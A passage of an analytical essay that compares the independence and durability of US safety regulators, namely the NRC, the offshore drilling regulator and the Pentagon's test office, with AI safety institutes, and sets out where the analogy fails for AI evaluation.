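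The Trump administration has gone much further since 2025. It required the NRC to send major rules to the White House for review, and in May 2025 Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations and decide on new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its Democratic commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without alleging misconduct. He also told the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, to use its own authority to approve some experimental reactors outside its laboratories. The department therefore now judges the safety of some private companies' reactors.

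Faster approvals could bring benefits, and it is too early to know whether safety will suffer. But the administration weakened the 1974 separation without asking Congress to repeal it. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the NRC's members are also more exposed to removal by the president than the NTSB's, because the NRC issues licences and binding rules.

### Revenue and safety in offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service's duty to police safety conflicted with its duty to raise revenue. The agency, which the Interior Department created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, policed safety on their rigs, and collected royalties and other payments of about $13 billion a year from federal land and waters. The money went mostly to the Treasury and the states, so the agency's staff did not profit from it. But politicians of both parties wanted the revenue, and strict safety rules could slow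 the drilling that produced it.

The agency also depended on the industry for expertise. It adopted many technical standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbying group. In the Gulf of Mexico, about 55 inspectors covered some 3,000 facilities. The department's inspector general found that staff at one Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. One inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

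In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The presidential commission that investigated put much of the blame on BP and its contractors. It also found that the Minerals Management Service had put revenue ahead of safety and lacked the training and resources to oversee drilling in deep water. Gifts from oil companies to agency staff got more press coverage, but the lack of expertise probably mattered more, because even an honest inspector can't challenge a well design without understanding it.

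Within a month of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency to be broken up. By October 2011, separate bodies were responsible for leasing, safety and revenue. Britain had made a similar change in 1991, when it moved offshore safety out of its energy department after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

The reform has been only moderately durable. In 2016 the new safety bureau issued stricter rules on the equipment that seals a well in an emergency. The first Trump administration loosened them in 2019, dropping a requirement that the government approve the outside organisations that verify such equipment. The Biden administration tightened some of the rules again in 2023. Salazar also made the split by departmental order, so a later secretary could merge the bureaus without a vote in Congress. Ministers could likewise reorganise Britain's AI institute without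 a vote in Parliament.

### The Pentagon's test office

Weapons testers face a conflict of interest that AI evaluators would recognise. The army, navy and air force test weapons that they have asked Congress to pay for, and a bad result can threaten a programme on which careers and factories depend. In response, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, a civilian who oversees tests of how weapons perform in realistic combat conditions. The Pentagon had opposed the post, and the first director did not take office until 1985.

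The law protects the findings of the Pentagon's director of operational testing much better than it protects the director's job. The president can dismiss the director at any time, but the director must send an annual report to Congress and the defence secretary at the same time. The secretary may add comments. Before a major weapon can enter full production, the director must tell Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works. The director's office has a right to the department's test data, and the law largely bars the manufacturer's employees from taking part in the operational tests.

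These rules had an early success in 1985, when the defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after realistic tests showed that it was little better than existing weapons. The army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. For years the office also published detailed accounts of faults in the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most expensive programme, but it could not stop the purchases. The government had bought more than 900 F-35s under the label of low-rate production before it approved full production in 2024.

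In 2022, the office began producing a restricted edition of its yearly report, and the public edition became less complete. As with a classified annex, outsiders can't judge why a detail is missing from the public edition.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and the change would save over $300 million a year. According to press reports, the office had recently decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, Trump's missile-defence project. Critics suspected a connection, but there is no public proof of one.

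The duty to report survived because Hegseth could not change the law, but the law did not set the size of the office's staff. A director with half the staff can still report truthfully to Congress, though probably on fewer weapons and in less detail.

### The five cases compared

| Body | What it depended on | What failed or held | Reform | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, aircraft approval | Boeing staff who checked designs on its behalf | Failed on the 737 MAX, after years of very safe flying | 2020 law on disclosure, interference and delegation | Mostly, by the FAA's own account |
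| NTSB, crash investigation | Company engineers who help establish the facts | Held, with findings against Boeing, Tesla and the FAA | Full separation in 1974 | Yes, but a member's dismissal in 2025 tests it |
| NRC, reactor safety | Industry fees and presidential appointments | Mixed, with a strong safety record and some deference | Separation from promotion in 1974 | For 50 years, now under heavy pressure |
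| Minerals Management Service, offshore drilling | Industry standards, and politicians who wanted revenue | Failed before Deepwater Horizon | Break-up in 2010–2011 | Partly, since later governments rewrote the safety rules |
| Pentagon test office | The military's data and the defence secretary's staffing decisions | Held on findings, with little power to stop purchases | Creation in 1983 with a duty to report | The duty did, but the office lost half its staff |

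The two bodies with the best records of publishing unwelcome findings don't decide whether a product can be sold or used, which may have helped them. An FAA official who withholds approval delays a plane and has to answer for the cost, whereas an NTSB investigator only has to be right about the cause of a crash. Five cases are too few to prove this, but the pattern is encouraging for AI safety institutes, which also produce findings and leave the decisions to others.

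The encouragement has limits, because both bodies also have a legal right to evidence that most institutes lack.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI has few agreed test standards. When a Boeing pilot took ten seconds to react in a test, anyone who knew about it could compare the result with the four seconds in federal guidance. AI testers have no equivalent number for how much help with a pathogen is too much, or for how long they must try to break a safeguard before calling it strong. A developer can therefore dismiss a harsh report as a matter of opinion, and an institute can soften one without breaking any rule. Standards would not solve the whole problem, since Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations.

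There are also very few frontier developers. In a crash investigation, the airline, the pilots' union and the engine maker often have opposing interests, and each has reason to correct a misleading claim by another. Only the developer knows a closed AI model well, and it would not let a rival's engineers examine it. The NRC oversees dozens of reactors with many owners, so a quarrel with one owner does not cut it off from the rest of the industry. An institute that quarrelled with OpenAI or Anthropic would lose a large share of its most important work. The FAA's example is not reassuring, and its position is closer to an institute's because Boeing is the only American manufacturer of large airliners.

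AI models are also replaced much faster than aircraft. The FAA first approved the 737 in 1967 and was still approving new versions nearly 60 years later, so a lesson from one model could remain useful for decades. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation. If an AI institute took that long, then at this autumn's rate of releases, few people might still be using the model when the full report came out. The NTSB publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and AI institutes could do the same while they work on the analysis.

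Finally, AI has no long accident record that testers can learn from or that anyone can use to check their warnings. Suppose an institute has tested 30 models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each model had the same independent chance *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. This is still 5% when *p* is about 0.095, so the clean record can't confidently rule out a risk of nearly one in ten per model. US airlines make more than 10 million flights a year, so they can learn far more from a decade without a major accident.

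A short record also makes pressure harder to detect. If the NTSB wrongly cleared a faulty part, the same part might soon fail on other planes and reveal the mistake. But if an AI institute understated a rare but terrible risk, years could pass without any sign of the error, and a company or minister could cite those years as proof that the institute was right.
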